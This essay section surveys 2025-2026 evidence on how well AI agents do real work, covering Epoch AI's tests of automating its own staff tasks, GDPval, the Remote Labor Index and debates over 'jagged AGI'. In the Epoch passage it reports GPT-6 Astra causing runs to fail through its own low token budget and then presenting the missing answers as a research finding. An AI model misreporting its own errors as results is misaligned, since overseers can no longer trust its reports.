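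The essay also doubted a forecast by two Anthropic researchers that agents would use computers reliably by the end of 2026. That date has now arrived, and neither side was clearly right. Agents are reliable at short tasks in common office programs but still fail most of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0.

In December 2025, Patel also argued that if models could soon learn on the job, companies would be wasting money on copies of browsers and spreadsheets for training them, since people don't rehearse every program before they start a job. Patel expected companies to release something called continual learning within a year, and human-level learning at work to take another five to ten. Companies sell systems that improve at a customer's tasks, which fits the first prediction. The gap between agents' scores on Linux and on iPhones fits the argument about rehearsal, because an agent that learned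 on the job would not need thousands of practice machines for each platform.

Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, made a broader argument in *GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent* (August 2025). Newman thought models had improved greatly at reasoning but still lacked several other skills needed for open-ended work. This is harder to test than Patel's view, because a skeptic can always add another missing skill. But it fits how agents' failures have changed since 2025, from clicking the wrong button to submitting an unfinished job.

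### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a test from February 2026, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that Epoch's staff had done. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test had grown to six models and 11 tasks by October. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standard Epoch sets for its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

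In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple one. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

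*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round of tests from November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

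A longer window probably would not have stopped Astra from mistaking its own setup error for a discovery, since it had chosen the budget itself. The cause of its trouble with key findings is less clear. An Epoch employee learns which findings matter partly from months of seeing what readers and colleagues respond to, so Astra's apparent poor judgment may be a lack of experience. Patel's view and the view that models lack judgment both predict this result.

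A narrower test supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents ran plenty of experiments but lacked a good idea, or the persistence to find one.

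### Freelance projects and professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval covers more kinds of work than Epoch's test. It draws tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

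The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on the remote-work marketplace Upwork. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work per project. People judge whether the AI agent's result for each project is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of results that are.

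| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some reports list Fable 5's rate as 16.1% because the first run covered only 218 of the projects. Hinchcliffe notes that the November score comes from Anthropic.

GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval, but the newer GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This gap is the best evidence I can see that using a screen is a bottleneck. GDPval tasks provide the source files and mostly require text or Office documents, so the model barely needs a graphical interface. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the Remote Labor Index mostly requires multimedia, because graders had to be able to evaluate the output visually. An agent may need Blender for a ring design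 or Kdenlive for a video.

But those projects also demand taste. In the original 2025 study, 45.6% of the failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the lazy design of its prongs was a telltale flaw. The agents had a screen tool, more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, yet some still produced work that no client would pay for.

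The index offers weaker evidence about memory. If agents failed mainly because they lost track of long jobs, their success rate should drop as projects take humans longer. The Center for AI Safety finds that it stays flat or rises slightly. But human hours are a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes. A model can finish hours of human coding in minutes, yet may be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly. Breaking down the results by the agent's steps might show a different pattern.

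Anthropic's November comparison is more useful here. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, though all three have context windows of about a million tokens. Over 240 projects, a 20-point lead is too large to be luck. Fable 5.2 may use its window and its screen better than the others, and differences in harness or budget could explain part of the lead. But its success rate was nearly double the others' without a longer window, which is evidence against the view that window size is what holds agents back.

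Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, arguing that frontier models will matter most in a few fields. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track peak ability, but a test of breadth should include government and real estate.

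### The "AGI era" and its doubters

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026. The case for that claim is largely that one model can now fill in forms, do research and install software. Ethan Mollick, who uses the term "jagged AGI", accepts most of that case but says the gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. When asked to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable 5.2 first built an accurate but joyless website with tests, then a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but didn't identify any of them itself.

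Mollick also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year. Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a newsletter for equipment sales reps. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. The test stopped before showing whether the model could run the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, adds that Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that the difference appears on hard, complex or long tasks.

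Steelman Labs' claim that computer use is "far from solved" is less accurate now than when it appeared. The Office results contradict it for short tasks in familiar programs, but it still holds for iPhones and for workflows that take hours.

These readings conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different things. Brockman describes what one agent can attempt, Mollick describes what it does as well as an expert, and Steelman Labs describes what it does reliably through a screen. Mollick's reading seems the most accurate for breadth as an employer would mean it. Agents can now start almost any office task and finish many of them acceptably, but someone still has to notice when the result is joyless, cluttered or wrong.

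### An experiment that would decide

Removing a limit might also help without being necessary or sufficient. Harvey AI's legal tasks are already strong evidence that it isn't sufficient, because Fable 5.1 seldom meets every criterion on them, even though it doesn't need to use a screen and can reopen every file.

An experiment could measure how much each limit matters by running one model with a context window of 100,000 or a million tokens, with and without memory between tasks, and with and without screen access. Running all eight combinations on the 240 Remote Labor Index projects would take 1,920 attempts. At the $150 limit per project that the Center set for Fable 5, the models would cost at most $288,000, and human grading would be extra. A company that spends billions on training could easily afford this. The experiment would compare the number of fields in which the agent reaches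 a professional standard, because a higher average could come entirely from coding.

Existing experiments address parts of this question. Retaining reasoning and compacting the record greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without a larger context window. On OSWorld, adding application tools to the screen helped agents a lot if they were weak at using the screen, but only a little if they were strong at it. Each benchmark covers a single kind of task, so neither experiment can show an effect on breadth.

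They also don't measure how much an agent would gain from months of experience. Neither do GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, because no experience carries over from one task to the next. Testing that would take a long series of related jobs. For example, an agent could file 100 expense claims for the same employer, with corrections from the finance department after each one, once with memory and once without. If its hundredth claim is no better than its first, even with good notes, Patel is right about what is missing. If notes alone bring it up to the level of an experienced clerk, changing the model's weights is convenient but not necessary.

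Even large effects in all these experiments would not prove that the limits must be removed first. If today's best agent fails most jobs without a screen, a better one might still find another way to do them. No agent yet does acceptable work in most occupations, even with a million-token context window and good mouse control, so none has refuted the claim by doing so with a small window and poor mouse control.
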